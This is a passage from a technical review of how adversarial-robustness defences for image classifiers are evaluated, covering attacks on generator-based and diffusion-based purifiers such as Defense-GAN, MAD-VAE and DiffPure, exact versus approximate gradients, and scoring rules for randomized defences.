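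Morlock and Wang do not say whether the toolbox gradients passed through the VAE, but several details suggest that they did not. The results for each attack appear in one row, which gives the accuracy of the classifier alone and then with each of the four VAEs. Gradients through the VAEs would have produced different attacked images for each VAE, but the paper describes only one test set made with the six attacks. It also defines a white-box attacker as someone with access to at least the classifier and its weights, which does not require access to the VAE.

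The scores support the same conclusion. PGD reduced the classifier alone to 0.7 percent accuracy, but the version with the classification loss scored 98.8 percent on the PGD images. A white-box attack through the VAE would probably have lowered that score much further, because a VAE purifies an image in a single differentiable pass. MagNet's autoencoder has the same property, and it averaged only about 10 percent accuracy on MNIST in the white-box tests of Samangouei and colleagues. As evidence against this conclusion, the instructions that Morlock and Wang published with their code describe a script that runs white-box attacks against a trained MAD-VAE, but that description also fits a script that passes ready-made images through the VAE. The 98.8 percent therefore most likely measures robustness to an attacker who does not know that a purifier exists.

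The latent search skips the VAE's encoder and passes its gradient only through the decoder and the classifier. The four versions are therefore hard to compare, because each gives the attacker a different decoder. A decoder that produces more convincing digits may help the attacker as well as the defender. Morlock and Wang conjecture that Defense-VAE did best because its latent space is less structured. They also argue that changes of class may account for some of the successes.

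Neither test includes PGD through the encoder, the decoder and the classifier, which is the obvious attack. It needs one pass through each network per step and no approximation, and it would give all four versions the same search space. The latent search also used an L2 limit, whereas PGD and FGSM limit the largest change to any pixel, so a result under one limit does not bound accuracy under the other.

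### Two assessments of the same projection

The December 2017 version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* presents projection onto a generator's range as a way to protect a classifier. The July 2019 version by Ilyas and colleagues introduces the same procedure under a heading that describes it as ineffective. In a footnote, they say they do not propose it as a defence and use it only as "a prop to develop our attack".

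Most of the attacks in the 2017 version targeted the classifier without its projection, or a substitute for some part of the system, in one case an encoder trained to imitate the projection. An appendix tests a related defence that finds the code with a VAE's encoder, which makes the whole system differentiable. Single-step attacks through that encoder succeeded, but the images they produced typically failed against the version that finds the code by gradient descent. Ilyas and colleagues observed that descent found codes whose images were closer to the input and belonged to the right class. They concluded that the attack had fooled the encoder and that projection by descent did not share this weakness.

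That conclusion was reasonable for those images, but they had been optimised against a different method of finding the code. Their failure shows that sharing a generator is not enough for an attack to transfer. The 2017 version also included the search for pairs of generated images. That search used the same generator and classifier as the defence, but none of its pairs fooled the complete system.

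BPDA and the latent search with added noise are the two attacks on Defense-GAN that distinguish between the versions. Both took into account the projection that Defense-GAN actually performs, which the earlier attacks had not done.

The case against projection is therefore strong for Defense-GAN on MNIST, at a generous distance limit. It is weaker for the face classifier that appears in both versions, because the 0 percent accuracy claimed in 2019 contradicts the paper's own account of the experiment. Given the better attack on Defense-GAN, a similar one would probably break the face classifier too, but neither version reports that test.

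### What shared structure adds and what it hides

The best argument for attacking with the defence's own generator is that it makes the search easier. A latent code for Defense-GAN may have a few dozen numbers, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the smaller space makes the optimisation more manageable, and that searching over pairs of images only makes sense with a generator because most combinations of pixels don't look like real images. The generator's candidates also resemble the images that the purifier tends to preserve. An attack that follows pixel gradients may never reach such candidates, because turning one plausible digit into another requires changing many pixels together.

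The results on Defense-GAN support this argument. Latent search also found most of the errors that the toolbox attacks on MAD-VAE missed, although the two kinds of attack used different limits.

The same property makes latent search unreliable as the only test. The search finds few candidates when the generator covers the real images near x poorly. A defence can also overfit to the generator's artefacts. When Ilyas and colleagues used too many generated pairs to train their MNIST classifier, it could end up guessing at random on real digits. They settled on one batch of 50 pairs after every five passes through the training set with ordinary pixel attacks.

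Athalye and colleagues found that an attack that takes account of the defence can even do worse than one that ignores it. Their example was local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a number computed from an image's distances to its nearest neighbours. Other researchers had proposed LID for recognising adversarial examples, though not as a complete defence, and their own adaptive attack, which added a penalty for a suspicious LID value, never succeeded. The nearest neighbours change as the attack alters the image, so reducing the distance to the current ones is a poor guide to the best change.

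Athalye and colleagues dropped the penalty and searched only for images that the classifier would mislabel with high confidence. These images reduced its accuracy to 2 percent at an L∞ limit of 0.015. The LID detector accepted 97 percent of them as normal, compared with 98 percent of unaltered images. Testing both attacks takes little effort, and here the one that used no knowledge of the detector was enough to defeat the defence.

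### A generator trained by the attacker

An attacker can also train a separate generator H on similar images and search its latent space. The candidate H(z) usually lies outside the range of the defence's generator G, so the projection changes it and the attacker can no longer ignore the projection. The gradient has to pass back through the classifier, then the projection, using one of the methods in the previous section, and finally H. An attacker who does not know the defence can omit the projection and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the defended classifier.

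If the ranges are flat, it is easy to calculate how much using the wrong generator weakens the attack. If the attacker moves an image 2 units along the range of H, and that direction makes an angle of 60 degrees with the range of G, the reconstruction moves 2 · cos 60° = 1 unit. At 20 degrees it moves 1.88 units. Two generators trained on the same digits probably have many directions in common, but the angle has to be measured for each pair.

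Swapping the generator while keeping the defence, norm and limit fixed answers questions that a shared generator cannot:

- If the search succeeds with G and fails with H, the weakness may come from images peculiar to G. Before drawing this conclusion, the evaluator should check that H can reproduce the test images about as closely as G does.
- If it succeeds with H and fails with G, there are adversarial examples outside the range of G, or the search with G was poor.
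- If several defences have different generators, as the MAD-VAE versions do, one H for all of them gives every defence the same set of candidate images.

Some published attacks come close to this test. In the Latent Transfer Attack, Shaar and colleagues search the latent space of Stable Diffusion's VAE and test the resulting images on DiffPure, which uses a separately trained diffusion model. Their search targets a classifier without the purifier, so if the attack fails on DiffPure, the cause could be the generator or the fact that the search ignored the defence. Song, Kushman and colleagues attacked certified classifiers with a generator of their own, but those classifiers had no generator to compare it with.

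In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the classifier trained on pixel attacks had no generator either, and a latent attack through StyleGAN reduced its accuracy to 7.2 percent. But StyleGAN had also produced all of the classifier's training and test images, so the two were not fully independent. The imitation encoder in the 2017 version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* replaced the search for a code, not the generator. None of these experiments compares attacks through different generators on the same purifier.

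### Choosing attacks that cover different weaknesses

The table lists the main options for attacking a defence that purifies an image with a generator and then classifies it. All the attacks have to stay within the same distance limit, and every final image has to go through the complete defence.

| Attack | Search space | Route of the gradient | Generator used | Knowledge of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
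| PGD on the classifier alone | All images within the limit | Classifier | None | Classifier only |
| PGD through the defence | All images within the limit | Classifier and purifier, with exact or approximate derivatives | The defence's own | Complete |
| BPDA with the identity | All images within the limit | Classifier, at the real reconstruction | The defence's own, on the forward pass | Complete |
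| Latent search with the defence's generator | Images in its range and within the limit | Classifier and generator, skipping the projection | The defence's own | Complete |
| Latent search with an independent generator | Images in the attacker's range and within the limit | Classifier, purifier if known, and the attacker's generator | The attacker's own | Classifier only, or complete |
| Search using outputs, such as NES | All images within the limit | No derivatives | The defence's own, inside each query | Outputs only |

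An evaluation needs attacks that differ in every column, because several attacks from one row can fail for the same reason. In the MAD-VAE toolbox tests, for example, FGSM, its randomised version, its momentum version and PGD all follow the classifier's gradient on the pixels. Morlock and Wang left PGD and the momentum version out of the VAE's training and counted them as new attacks, although both apply FGSM steps repeatedly and the training included FGSM.

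The search-space column shows what remains untested when an attack fails. An evaluator who can run only two attacks on a projection defence should therefore combine a latent search with a pixel attack that runs the real projection. If the purifier takes a single differentiable pass, PGD through the whole system should come first. A recent example is the defence in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (2025), which uses a simple autoencoder trained on normal images as its projection. Standard software can differentiate an autoencoder without approximation.

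The last column needs to be more precise than "white-box". Yang et al., in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, describe their method as robust even if attackers are aware that the defence exists. An attacker could know it exists without having the purifier's weights or a gradient through it. A report should therefore state, for each attack, which networks the attacker could read, which ones the gradient passed through, and whether the defence had trained on images from the same attack.

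## Exact gradients through diffusion and Langevin purifiers

Diffusion and Langevin purifiers take many more steps than an autoencoder. DiffPure, the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues, calls its network 100 times for each CIFAR-10 image, and the Langevin purifier of Hill and colleagues makes 1,500 updates. Both have an exact gradient, but ordinary backpropagation through so many steps needs more memory than most graphics cards have. Many evaluations therefore approximated the gradient, which made several defences look much more robust than they were.

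### The steps an attack has to differentiate

DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it in small steps. With the noise schedule given by Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, 100 steps of noise leave the image about 95 percent of its amplitude and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. That is about five times the usual attack limit of 8/255, which is 0.063 on the same scale from −1 to 1. One denoising step is

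x_(t−1) = (x_t − c_t · N(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t · Z,

where x_t is the image with t steps of noise left, N is the network's estimate of that noise, and Z is fresh Gaussian noise. The schedule sets the numbers β_t, c_t and σ_t. At t = 100, c_t is about 0.006 and σ_t about 0.045, so the step subtracts a little of the estimated noise and adds a little new noise.

This is the discrete version, known as DDPM. Nie and colleagues use a continuous version, a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which they solve numerically with a step size of 0.001. On CIFAR-10 this also takes 100 steps.

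To find the gradient for the input pixels, an attack starts with the gradient at the purified image and multiplies it by the derivative of each denoising step, from last to first. Each step's derivative includes the derivative of the whole denoising network.

In Langevin purification, each update subtracts (τ²/2) · ∇U(X) from the image X and adds noise, where U is the energy network. The update contains a gradient, so its derivative is I − (τ²/2) · H, where I is the identity matrix and H holds the second derivatives of U. An exact attack needs these second derivatives at all 1,500 updates.

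Ordinary backpropagation stores every layer's intermediate values at every step, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2 GB diffusion model that needed up to 25 GB after five recorded denoising steps on images of 256 × 256 pixels. At that rate, 100 steps would take more than 400 GB.

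### Approximations that save memory

BPDA avoids the problem by leaving the purifier out of the backward pass. In tests by Nie and colleagues, DiffPure kept 81.4 percent accuracy under BPDA. Some new defences are still tested with it. *PurSAMERE* (2026) fixes the purifier's random numbers, gives them to the attacker, and compares purifiers on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of BPDA. It also runs 200 steps to make up for the approximate gradient, but the same error can recur at every step, so these accuracies may be loose upper bounds.

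For their main test, Nie and colleagues wanted full gradients to compare DiffPure with adversarial training under AutoAttack, so they used the adjoint method. It solves a second differential equation backwards from the purified image, reconstructing each earlier state from the later one and updating the gradient at the same time. Memory use is constant because the method doesn't store the intermediate states. Under AutoAttack, DiffPure kept 70.64 percent accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255.

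The adjoint gradient is exact only if the steps are infinitely small. Suppose a forward step shrinks a number by 10 percent and the backward solver enlarges it by 10 percent. One step each way gives 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the original, and ten steps each way give 0.90. The solver then computes derivatives at states that did not occur in the forward pass. DiffPure's steps are much smaller than in this example, and Nie and colleagues report that making them ten times smaller barely changed its robust accuracy. Numerical error may therefore not fully explain why the attack was weak.

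Lee and Kim compared gradient methods under the same attack, PGD with 200 steps and 20 noise draws. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4 percent with the adjoint gradient and 46.8 percent with a surrogate chain, which removes the same total noise in fewer, longer steps so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. Images attacked using the surrogate are then tested on the full defence. They also attacked GDMP, a diffusion purifier that uses the input to guide denoising, and its accuracy fell from 75.6 percent under BPDA to 24.1 percent.

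They also tested SODEF, a defence that uses a differential equation but no diffusion model. Its classifier alone scored 53.7 percent under AutoAttack. With SODEF added, the score was 57.8 percent under adjoint gradients and 49.3 percent under exact ones. The adjoint method had made SODEF appear to improve robustness when it actually reduced it.

Lee and Kim recommend backpropagating through the whole defence when memory allows, and otherwise using a surrogate chain rather than the adjoint method. They also recommend PGD with averaged gradients over AutoAttack, which left DiffPure at 63.6 percent even with the better gradient.

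### DiffAttack's extra loss

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) addresses both the memory problem and the vanishing gradient. It saves memory by storing the intermediate images and rebuilding the computation one segment at a time during the backward pass. Memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 diffusion steps, whereas ordinary backpropagation could not handle 30 steps on the same GPU.

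To counter vanishing gradients, they add a second loss at intermediate steps. For a sample of noise levels, it measures the distance between the noisy image on the way in and the partly denoised image at the same level on the way out. The attack maximises

classification loss + λ · average distance.

The added loss acts directly on the early denoising steps, so its gradient passes through fewer layers. Kang and colleagues prove that a large gap between the two distributions of images implies a large error in the denoiser. This supports using the loss to disrupt purification, but a badly reconstructed image can still get the right label. If λ is too large, the attack may use up its distance allowance on poor reconstructions that do not change the predicted class.

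DiffAttack reportedly reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64 to 46.88 percent. A later recheck of its images gave a higher figure.

### Checkpointing, one step at a time

Gradient checkpointing computes the exact gradient by storing a few values and recomputing the rest. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, apply it to both kinds of purifier. Hill also led the work on the Langevin defence. For one random run of a diffusion purifier, the procedure is as follows:

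1. Add noise to the image and run all the denoising steps without recording the network's inner values. Save only the image state and the random noise at each step.
2. Classify the purified image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to it.
3. Load the state before the last denoising step, together with its noise. Run that one step again, this time recording the inner values.
4. Multiply the gradient by the derivative of this step, then delete the recorded values.
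5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the previous state until the first denoising step is done.
6. Multiply by the derivative of the initial noising, which is just the factor that scaled the image.

For example, suppose a purifier acts on a single number u in three steps. Each step replaces u with u − 0.1u³ + noise, and the noise values are 0.1, −0.1 and 0. Starting from 1, the saved states are 1, 1 and 0.8, and the output is 0.749. The derivative of a step is 1 − 0.3u², which is 0.808 at the last saved state and 0.7 at the other two. Multiplying these backwards from the last step gives 0.808, then 0.566, then 0.396, which is the exact derivative of the output with respect to the starting value.

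The noise does not appear in these derivatives because each step only adds it. In this example, an attacker who saves every state does not need the noise, but one who saves only the starting state needs the original noise to reconstruct the others. Fresh noise of −0.1, 0.1 and 0 would give the states 1, 0.8 and 0.849 and the derivative of a different run, 0.443. The attacker also needs the original noise if a defence uses it in more complicated ways.

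The saved states take little space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, or about 12 kilobytes at 32-bit precision, so 1,500 states and their noise take about 37 megabytes. Du and colleagues keep them in main memory and load them onto the graphics card one at a time. Memory use on the card stayed constant as the chain grew, and the running time doubled. Ordinary backpropagation through the energy-based defence ran out of memory beyond 150 updates, even with a single image.

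Code can compute wrong gradients even when the theory behind it is correct. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found faults in all the earlier checkpointing code it examined, including rounding that gave the network slightly different time inputs on the forward and backward passes. Du and colleagues compared their checkpointed gradients with those from ordinary backpropagation, and the two agreed to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷.

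### The MEFA results on DiffPure

Du and colleagues attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ limit of 8/255, using 100 steps and 20 noise draws per step. The classifier was WideResNet-28-10, which labelled 95.1 percent of the images correctly without a purifier. For the main comparison they used APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

They measured the attack's success in a separate step. After the attack, they saved each final image, purified it 50 times with fresh noise, averaged the classifier's outputs and took the highest-scoring class. They also reported results for a single purification, which is how DiffPure normally works. The table compares published accuracies with their own measurements.

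| Gradient through DiffPure | Published accuracy | Du and colleagues, one purification | Du and colleagues, 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40%, Nie and colleagues | 80.39% | 86.08% |
| Adjoint method | 70.64%, Nie and colleagues | 88.33% | 91.67% |
| Surrogate chain | 46.84%, Lee and Kim | 50.39% | 50.59% |
| DiffAttack | 46.88%, Kang and colleagues | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| Exact, with checkpointing | 53.5% and 45.8% in two earlier attacks, discussed below | 45.69% | 42.75% |

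Exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 42.75 percent, 28 points lower than with the adjoint method. The two tests used different images and versions of the attack, so the gradient may not account for the whole difference. The comparison with BPDA is better controlled because both attacks used the same 510 images and 50 purifications, and the gap was 43 points.

The adjoint row deserves less weight. Du and colleagues list 100 images for it, but the printed accuracies are not whole percentages, as they would have to be for 100 images. They are consistent with 60 images. Du and colleagues' rerun of the adjoint attack was also much weaker than the versions run by Nie and colleagues and by Lee and Kim, so it may not have used the method at full strength.

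The surrogate chain achieved most of the reduction in about 4 minutes per image, compared with 18 for the exact attack and 23 for the adjoint method. An evaluator could use the surrogate chain to choose attack settings and then run the final test with exact gradients.

### Why DiffAttack's figure rose

Accuracy on DiffAttack's images was 61.57 percent after 50 purifications, 14.7 points above the published 46.88 percent. Du and colleagues warn that an attack can overstate its success if it records a win the first time a random purification produces a wrong label. As with the repeated tries against Defense-GAN, each extra check gives the purifier another chance to fail. A purifier that fails on an image 5 percent of the time has a 99.4 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 independent checks.

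Rechecking with a single fresh purification raised the figure by 8.6 points, though some of this could reflect the choice of images. Averaging 50 purifications added the other 6.1 points, partly because averaging changes the defence and makes it more accurate even on clean images (93.3 percent compared with 89.0 for one run). The more relevant result for DiffPure as published, with one purification, is 55.49 percent, which reduces the exact attack's lead over DiffAttack from 19 points to about 10.

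Averaging also shows how consistently an attack fools the defence across runs, because the averaged prediction will almost certainly match the label, right or wrong, that most runs give. DiffAttack's images fooled the defence less often under averaging, so many must have fooled only a minority of runs. The exact attack's images fooled it slightly more often. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, however, averaging raised accuracy against the exact attack from 70.0 to 77.7 percent, which suggests that many of those images were borderline.

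Du and colleagues blame DiffAttack's weakness on approximate gradients. For the continuous purifier, they point out that DiffAttack's code uses the adjoint method. For the discrete purifier, the code they print as evidence multiplies a noising step's output by the incoming gradient, sums the result and differentiates the sum, which is a standard way to apply the chain rule exactly. DiffAttack's extra loss could plausibly explain the weakness instead, because even an exact gradient of a mixed objective may not lead to the most reliable misclassification. In experiments with corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues found that this loss offered no consistent advantage.

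### Other diffusion purifiers and datasets

The discrete purifier was less robust than DiffPure. Its accuracy with 50 purifications was 76.5 percent under BPDA, 67.7 percent against DiffAttack's images and 35.3 percent under the exact attack.

Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure on ImageNet at 4/255 with 50 steps. Accuracy fell to 22 percent with one classifier and 34 percent with another, compared with the 40.9 and 44.4 percent that Nie and colleagues had reported. Each test used only 100 images, so the sampling error is about 8 or 9 points either way.

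Approximate gradients can also distort comparisons between defences. Du and colleagues compared a discrete purifier trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures. Under BPDA, their accuracies were 76.5 and 43.3 percent, so the second looked far weaker. Under an attack using exact gradients, they were 35.5 and 37.9 percent, which is no meaningful difference. A purifier trained on food photographs had 82.8 percent accuracy on unattacked images but 7.7 percent under the exact attack.

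The same 60 images were attacked three times to measure the effect of chance. Accuracy ranged from 48.3 to 58.3 percent with one purification per image, and from 55.0 to 58.3 percent with 50. Repeated purification therefore made the measurement steadier, but it could not correct for an unrepresentative sample. Accuracy on these 60 images averaged 15 points above the result for all 510.

The full evaluation took nine days for each DiffPure experiment and four and a half days for each energy-based one, on four workstations with three modest graphics cards each. Later measurements take much less time because they reuse the saved attacked images. For the energy-based defence, validation took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for the full attack.

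### The energy-based defence

Du and colleagues report that exact gradients reduced the energy-based defence to 6.08 percent accuracy, compared with the original 54.9 percent under BPDA. The two figures come from different energy networks.

The original network uses LeakyReLU, which has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0.05 for negative ones. This makes the network piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero except where the slope changes. The matrix H is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the derivative of each Langevin update is the identity. An exact gradient passes through all 1,500 updates unchanged, as it does in BPDA, so the two attacks are identical on this network.

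To get useful second derivatives, Du and colleagues trained a new energy network with a smooth function in place of LeakyReLU. The function's slope rises gradually from 0.02 to 1, mostly within a few hundredths of zero. The new network was about as accurate as the original on clean images.

| Energy network | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with LeakyReLU | 54.90% published, 53.50% when rerun | Same gradient as BPDA |
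| Retrained, with a smooth function | 49.80% | 6.08% |

The fair comparison is on the smooth network, where a better gradient reduced apparent robustness from 49.80 to 6.08 percent, a drop of almost 44 points. A gradient computed through 1,500 updates can therefore still be useful, despite the length of the computation.

The best of these attacks still leaves the original network with 53.5 percent accuracy. The network is similar to the smooth version, so it is doubtful that it is really that robust, but the study does not test this directly. An evaluator could run the original network forwards and use the smooth function's derivatives on the backward pass. A simpler test would be to try the images that fooled the smooth version on the original network. Du and colleagues leave defences with non-smooth functions to future work.

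### An independent attack on DiffPure

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) had already attacked DiffPure with checkpointed gradients in *ADBM*, with a similar result. They used PGD with 200 steps and 20 noise draws on 512 CIFAR-10 images and repeated the attack three times. Accuracy under attack was 45.83 percent, compared with the 71.29 percent reported with the adjoint method. The 71.29 percent figure is for WideResNet-70-16, a larger classifier than the one in the MEFA study, so the two studies probably tested different classifiers.

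The agreement is still useful because the teams wrote their attacks separately. Kassis and colleagues obtained 48.05 percent with a single purification. The sampling error is roughly ±4 points for the two tests with about 500 images and ±6 points for Kassis and colleagues, who used 256, so the differences may be due to chance. The older figures of 70 and 81 percent mainly reflect how weak the early attacks were.

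Li and colleagues also checked whether more computation would strengthen their attack. Doubling the noise draws gave 45.64 percent and doubling the attack steps gave 46.16 percent, so neither made a meaningful difference. Attacking one image required 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 calls to the denoising network, not counting the calls that checkpointing repeats.

They then tested whether DiffPure needed its 100 denoising steps, using DDIM, a sampler that adds no noise during denoising. The extra steps made the defence harder to evaluate but no more robust. Accuracy under attack was 41.2 percent with 100 steps and 41.4 percent with one. Cutting the steps to one lowered clean accuracy only from 93.5 to 91.8 percent.

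This experiment also weakens an earlier argument for randomness during denoising. Nie and colleagues found that random denoising kept 70.6 percent accuracy under the adjoint attack, while a version without randomness kept only 39.9 percent, and they credited the randomness. Li and colleagues measured 45.8 and 41.2 percent. The methods are not identical, but most of the original 31-point advantage probably came from a failure of the attack.

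Some recent work makes full gradients practical to compute by using fewer denoising steps. *NADD* (2026) uses 38 and tests with PGD and 20 noise draws. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker, nine-step purifier, which allowed ordinary backpropagation. After 100 attack steps, its estimate of worst-case accuracy was 14.1 percent, or 9 of 64 images. Worst-case accuracy is a stricter measure than accuracy under one fresh purification, so this figure is not directly comparable with the DiffPure results. Even this small experiment took two days on two large graphics cards.

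### What an exact gradient does not guarantee

An exact gradient describes how the loss responds to a very small change in the input, but the loss may respond differently over a full attack step. LeakyReLU is the clearest example, because its exact gradient leaves out the corners where the energy's slope changes, and the image may cross many of them during purification.

Long chains can also amplify small changes. With the three-million-fold growth calculated earlier for 1,500 Langevin updates, an attack step of 2/255 would have a predicted effect on the purified image of more than 20,000 times the full brightness range. The image cannot change that much, so the prediction must become wrong long before the step is complete. The gradient would therefore be of little use to the attack, even though checkpointing would compute it correctly.

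A small gradient is harder to interpret. The purifier may be removing small changes, in which case the gradient is accurate and useful. Or the classifier's output may be flat near the current image, while a larger change would still fool it. Computing the same gradient more precisely cannot distinguish these cases.

Gradient ascent can stop at a poor local maximum too. Suppose the attacker may change one pixel by up to 8 levels. The loss has a low peak at +2, where the label is still correct, and a high peak at −6, where it is wrong. If the gradient at the starting point is positive, PGD climbs towards +2 and can stay there. A second run from −5 would find the error. The MEFA pseudocode runs only one attack per image, so restarts might lower its accuracies further.

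The gradient is exact only for the random runs that the attack samples. Averaging 20 runs estimates the gradient of the average output, and the estimate may still be noisy. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging can also weaken an attack when different runs require different changes to the input. The amount of computation also matters. An earlier checkpointed attack by Huanran Chen and colleagues left DiffPure with 53.5 percent accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute this result to too few attack steps or noise draws. Their own attack, which also used exact gradients, lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 45.8 percent.

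## Counting success when the defence is random

If a purifier draws new noise each time it runs, the classifier may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation that works for noise that can't be known in advance, and the evaluator has to decide how many wrong labels count as a successful attack.

### Averaging the gradient over random draws

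Many of the attacks described so far use expectation over transformation (EOT), which has a simple formula. Let φ₁ to φ_N be N independent draws of the purifier, f the classifier, L the loss and y the true class. At the attacked image x′, the attacker uses

gradient ≈ (1/N) · Σ ∇L(f(φᵢ(x′)), y).

As N grows, the gradient averaged over N random draws approaches the gradient of the expected loss. The sampling error is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Each draw needs its own forward and backward pass through the purifier.

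Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, attacked DiffPure on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. After 20 PGD steps, accuracy was 69.0 percent with one draw per step and 56.0 percent with ten. It fell to 48.9 percent with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. An attack of that strength on 1,024 ImageNet photographs took about seven days on eight graphics cards.

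Kassis and colleagues measured how much the averaged gradient varied between repeats for one CIFAR-10 image. The variation fell sharply as the number of draws rose to about 64, then levelled off. Running the draws in parallel makes this many practical for small images. One attack step took about 17 seconds with ten draws and 53 seconds with 128. Running 128 draws one after another would have taken about 36 minutes.

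### Three scoring rules

Suppose a defence misclassifies an attacked image with probability 0.3 each time it purifies the image, independently of the other times. It classifies the image correctly on a single try 70 percent of the time, but on all of ten tries only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent, of the time. If the defence purifies the image 50 times and takes a majority vote, an average of 15 answers are wrong, and the vote gives the right label more than 99 percent of the time.

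| Scoring rule | Failure rate 5% | Failure rate 30% | Failure rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on one purification | 95% | 70% | 40% |
| Correct on all of ten purifications | 60% | 2.8% | 0.01% |
| Correct by majority of 50 | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 6% |

The majority row assumes that all the wrong votes go to the same class. If they are spread over several classes, the true class can win with fewer than half the votes.

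Each rule describes a different deployment:

- A score from one purification suits a system that purifies each image once and gives the attacker no second chance.
- A majority score suits a defender who purifies every image many times and pays for it. On one graphics card, Kassis and colleagues needed 5.3 seconds to purify a CIFAR-10 image once, 6.5 seconds for ten copies and 26.5 seconds for 128.
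- A score that counts any failure within N tries suits an attacker who can resubmit an image and needs to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition login that allows five attempts. A spam filter that keeps no record of past messages sets no limit at all.

An average over images doesn't determine the other two scores. A defence that averages 70 percent may always be right on 70 percent of the images and never on the rest, in which case all three rules give 70 percent. It may also be right 70 percent of the time on every image, in which case the rules give 70, 2.8 and 99.8 percent.

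The evaluator therefore needs to purify each final image repeatedly. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of the probability of surviving M tries requires at least M purifications. With N purifications, the best unbiased estimate is the share of all possible selections of M of them that contain no failure. For 5 failures in 50 and M = 10, this is 31 percent. Raising the observed 90 percent survival rate to the tenth power gives 35 percent, but this method overestimates survival on average. Fifty fresh purifications per image, as in the MEFA validation, are enough to compute all three scores.

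### Errors without an attack

Counting an image as a failure if any try fails also lowers accuracy on clean images. If a purifier mislabels each clean image on 5 percent of tries, it will mislabel about 40 percent of them at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A ten-try score under attack is hard to interpret without the ten-try score on clean images.

This baseline depends on how errors are spread across images as well as on average clean accuracy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DiffPure was right on 91.0 percent of purifications of clean images. If every image had failed equally often, 39 percent would have been classified correctly in all ten tries. The actual figure was 76.6 percent, because the errors were concentrated on a minority of difficult images.

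On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the baseline matters even more. With DiffPure, only 26.5 percent of unattacked images were classified correctly in all ten tries. The best attack, at 4/255, reduced this to 4.7 percent. A reader who saw only the second figure would think the attack had caused nearly all the failures.

### DiffHammer's selective attack

EOT averages gradients over random runs, which works well when one perturbation fools most of them. Wang and colleagues argue that diffusion purifiers often have no such perturbation, so the gradients from different runs conflict. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss by 2 per level in 60 percent of runs, while darkening it raises the loss by 4 per level in the other 40 percent. The average gradient is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. PGD therefore darkens the pixel, even though this lowers the loss in 60 percent of runs, because the loss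 is steeper in the other 40 percent.

Their attack, DiffHammer, tries to find the largest group of runs that one perturbation can fool. With ten draws, each step works as follows:

1. Purify the current image ten times, and compute the loss and its gradient at each purified image. These gradients pass only through the classifier, so they take little time.
2. Search for one small change to the purified images that would raise the loss on as many of them as possible, using the gradients to predict its effect.
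3. Give each run a weight between 0 and 1, which is larger if the predicted loss is higher.
4. Add up the weighted gradients, and pass the total back through one representative run of the purifier. Combine the result with the gradient from earlier steps and update the image.

Backpropagating through one run instead of ten takes about a tenth of the time and loses little accuracy. DiffPure's ten-try score was 1.2 points lower with full gradients for all ten runs.

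Wang and colleagues tested 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier. The attacks ran for up to 150 steps over three restarts and used ten draws. The third purifier in the table, LM, adjusts the image to reduce the diffusion model's denoising error. Each cell gives the average accuracy after a single purification, then the share of images classified correctly after all ten.

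| Purifier | No attack | PGD with averaged gradients | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 91.0%, 76.6% | 52.7%, 31.1% | 42.5%, 22.7% |
| GDMP | 93.3%, 83.8% | 49.4%, 36.9% | 41.6%, 27.5% |
| LM | 87.8%, 74.6% | 18.0%, 9.4% | 16.2%, 8.0% |

DiffHammer usually came close to its final result within 10 to 30 steps. Against DiffPure, it lowered the average score by ten points more than PGD did, so its advantage doesn't depend on the ten-try rule.

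Two settings limit what can be concluded from the absolute numbers. These tests ran DiffPure with 20 denoising steps instead of the original 100. The published pseudocode also keeps the lowest score from any attack step, which gives the attacker many more tries than the ten allowed in the clean baseline. Retesting each final image with fresh noise would remove this advantage, as it would for the search over noise lengths on Defense-GAN.

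### DiffBreak's argument about steering the diffusion model

Diffusion purification rests on the idea that the model outputs only natural images and so discards the attack. Kassis and colleagues argue in *DiffBreak* that a gradient attack makes the diffusion model itself produce images that the classifier gets wrong. For an input x, the probability of a wrong label is

Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | u) · p(u | x) du,

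where u is a purified image and p(u | x) is the distribution of purified images that x leads to. The classifier's answer for a particular u is the same whichever input produced it, so x can affect Q only through p(u | x). An attack that raises Q must therefore shift the purifier's output towards misclassified images. The proof also shows that ordinary gradients, averaged over enough draws, estimate the gradient of Q. On this view a standard attack with EOT already exploits the diffusion model, and needs no additional loss or selection of runs.

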